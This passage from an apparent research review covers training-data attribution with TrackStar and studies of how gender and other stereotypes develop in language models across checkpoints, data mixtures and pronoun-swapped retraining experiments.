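TrackStar also downweights the parts of a gradient shared by all queries of the same form. Questions about people's birthplaces, for example, share some wording, so documents that match only that wording would otherwise rank too high. This resembles subtracting the average of control words.

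Chang and colleagues evaluated the rankings on 5,415 facts. For each fact, they checked whether the ten highest-ranked passages included one that states it. They also trained the finished model for one step on each of those ten passages and measured the average change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Ranking method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
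|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matching words) | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradients without length correction | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradients with length correction | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Ordinary search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar found changed the model more. In a separate test on Wikipedia, even sentences labelled as stating the fact had less effect than those TrackStar selected (+0.52% against +0.90%).

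Many influential passages support an answer indirectly. The model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The passage TrackStar ranked highest was about a different man named Alemayehu, a political scientist in California, so the model may have guessed the city from the first name. For another prompt, the model wrongly gave English as the language of "Présent". One of the top passages repeated many times that an entry was only available in English, which would make "English" a more likely answer to any question about language. Training-data attribution can therefore provide evidence of both carried-over associations and frequency effects, if someone reads the passages.

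The gap may also partly reflect when the researchers measured influence. By the end of training, a model has already learned common facts, so another passage stating one of them hardly changes it, though the same passage could have changed it a lot when the model first saw it. Chang and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why passages stating the most common facts ranked lower. So a document's small influence on the finished model is weak evidence that it didn't teach the model the association.

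TrackStar's tests concerned facts, not social bias. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) cites two studies that estimated how individual training samples contribute to bias, one by Brunet and colleagues (2019) on word embeddings and one by Silva and colleagues (2022). The paper suggests that Pythia's complete record of its training data could help such work.

To trace a stereotype about group B, an auditor could use the difference between two log-probabilities instead of a single output. The gradient of ln p(lazy | B) − ln p(lazy | control group) measures how a training step would change the gap between the groups. A document that makes "lazy" more likely by a similar proportion after both groups would have little effect on this gap. If the top-ranked documents call group B lazy, the association was probably recalled from them, whereas documents that describe a neighbouring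 people this way would suggest it was carried over from that group.

### How bias develops during training

Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, show when a bias appears. Yahia and colleagues examined more than 780 of them. In OLMo 2 1B, bias scores rose most sharply in roughly the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was acquiring general language ability. After that, they stayed fairly level, even through the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

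If the model learned its stereotypes in the first 7% of training, gradients from the finished model may miss the documents responsible, which is a reason to apply training-data attribution to early checkpoints. But early learning doesn't distinguish stereotypes from frequency effects, because models learn word frequencies early too. The study's correlation between bias and PMI is better evidence, since PMI adjusts for word frequency.

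The checkpoint from before any training is also a useful control, because an untrained model can't have learned a stereotype. These are the percentages of CrowS-Pairs sentences for which an early run of OLMo 2 1B preferred the stereotyped version:

| Type of stereotype | Before training | After 21,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 56.9 | 63.8 |
| Race | 53.0 | 56.9 |
| Nationality | 38.4 | 50.9 |
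| Sexual orientation | 26.9 | 36.6 |
| Religion | 20.7 | 38.7 |
| All types | 46.1 | 57.5 |

On this benchmark, a score of 50 is supposed to mean no overall preference, but the untrained model was far from 50 for several types. The scoring method can explain this. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so a sentence's log-probability depends mostly on how many tokens it has. Yahia and colleagues divided the log-probability by the sentence's length in bytes, which favours sentences with few tokens for their length. A long group name that the tokenizer keeps whole therefore raises a sentence's score even in an untrained model.

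A score's distance from 50 is a poor measure of what the model learned, because it ignores where the score started. After 21,000 steps, the nationality score was close to neutral at 50.9, but it had risen by 12.5 points. The gender score was much further from 50 and had risen by only 6.9. Subtracting the starting value is an imperfect correction, since the effect of token counts may change as the model learns.

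Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of text. Removing Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50 on both benchmarks, but raised race scores on one and lowered them on the other. For one pair of text collections, the StereoSet score was 61.0 with the first alone, 61.9 with the second alone, and 63.5 with a mixture of one quarter the first and three quarters the second.

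Differences this small may be random. Among ten smaller models trained on the same text with different random seeds, StereoSet scores had a standard deviation of 0.84 points, so two runs would typically differ by about 1.2 points from the seed alone. The 2.5-point difference between the mixture and the first collection is about twice that, which is only modest evidence of an effect from the text when the study compares so many recipes with one run each.

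A model's bias doesn't depend only on its training text. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) trained two kinds of model on the same data, one that fills in blanks and one that continues a text, then had them choose pronouns for sentences about people in various jobs. The fill-in-the-blank models chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often. Part of the difference may come from the measurement, because these models predicted a masked pronoun while the others compared whole sentences. Both kinds still strongly favored male pronouns.

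### Changing the training text

The most direct evidence comes from altering the training text and retraining the model. Biderman and colleagues did this with Pythia models of four sizes. They repeated the last 7% of training from a checkpoint, keeping the same text in the same order but replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21% this way.

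Every model gave fewer stereotyped answers on WinoBias. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring stereotyped pronouns to favouring the opposite ones. Scores on CrowS-Pairs also fell, most clearly in the larger models.

The change clearly caused the drop, but it both weakened the link between "he" and jobs such as carpenter and made "she" far more common everywhere. If a test has equal numbers of stereotypically male and female jobs, a model that always answers "she" gives the stereotyped answer exactly half the time. Word frequency alone could therefore explain a drop towards 50%, but it less easily explains the largest model's drop below 50%.

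In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a narrower change, swapping the gender of pronouns only in documents that mentioned jobs for which OLMo 2 showed a bias. They did this separately for stereotypically male and female jobs and retrained the models over a short stretch early in training. They then tested the models on sentences about two people with different jobs, where the model had to say which person "he" or "she" referred to. They measured bias by how much more often the model was right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype.

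Bias fell for both sets of jobs in both the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models. Frequency is a less likely explanation here than in the Pythia experiment, because both versions of each sentence offer the model the same two jobs as answers, so the priors of those answers largely cancel. Swapping the same number of pronouns in documents about other jobs would be a useful further control. The researchers also didn't check whether each pronoun referred to the person with the job, so the experiment shows that jobs and pronouns appearing together in a document matters, but it doesn't show that the documents stated a stereotype.

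A similar experiment on facts shows how much a search for co-occurrence can miss. Nadkarni and colleagues chose facts that the models had learned during a certain stretch of training, such as the capital of France. They replaced every document in that stretch that mentioned both names (here "France" and "Paris"), then trained again. Accuracy fell but was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common answer would give. Only replacing every document that mentioned either name, which was 17% to 44% of the text, kept the models from learning the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts barely changed.

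The models might have learned the remaining facts from earlier text or by combining documents that each mentioned one of the names. A stereotype could also arise from combining documents, if one links a group to an occupation and another links that occupation to a trait. A search for documents that mention both the group and the trait would then find nothing.

Nadkarni and colleagues also tested documents that ordinary search methods had matched to exam questions. Replacing those found by BM25 lowered accuracy on recently learned questions by 13 to 42 points. In the TrackStar study, passages found by BM25 had little effect on a finished model. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the first removed many documents and the second added one at a time, but the difference in results fits the idea that such documents matter most while a model is still learning.

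The same approach could settle the case of the punctual Liechtensteiners. A researcher would train several small models from scratch on different versions of the same text:

| Change to the text | If the model recalled the link | If it carried the link over from Germans |
|---|---|---|
| Remove passages that call Liechtensteiners punctual | The link weakens | Little change |
| Remove passages that call Germans punctual | Little change | The link weakens |
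| Remove as many passages that call other groups punctual | Little change | Little change |

The researcher would have to train the models from scratch, because a checkpoint may already have learned the link from earlier text. The researcher would also need to train each version several times. Nadkarni and colleagues got slightly different results when they repeated the same stretch of training on identical text. They attribute the differences to how training is divided among processors.
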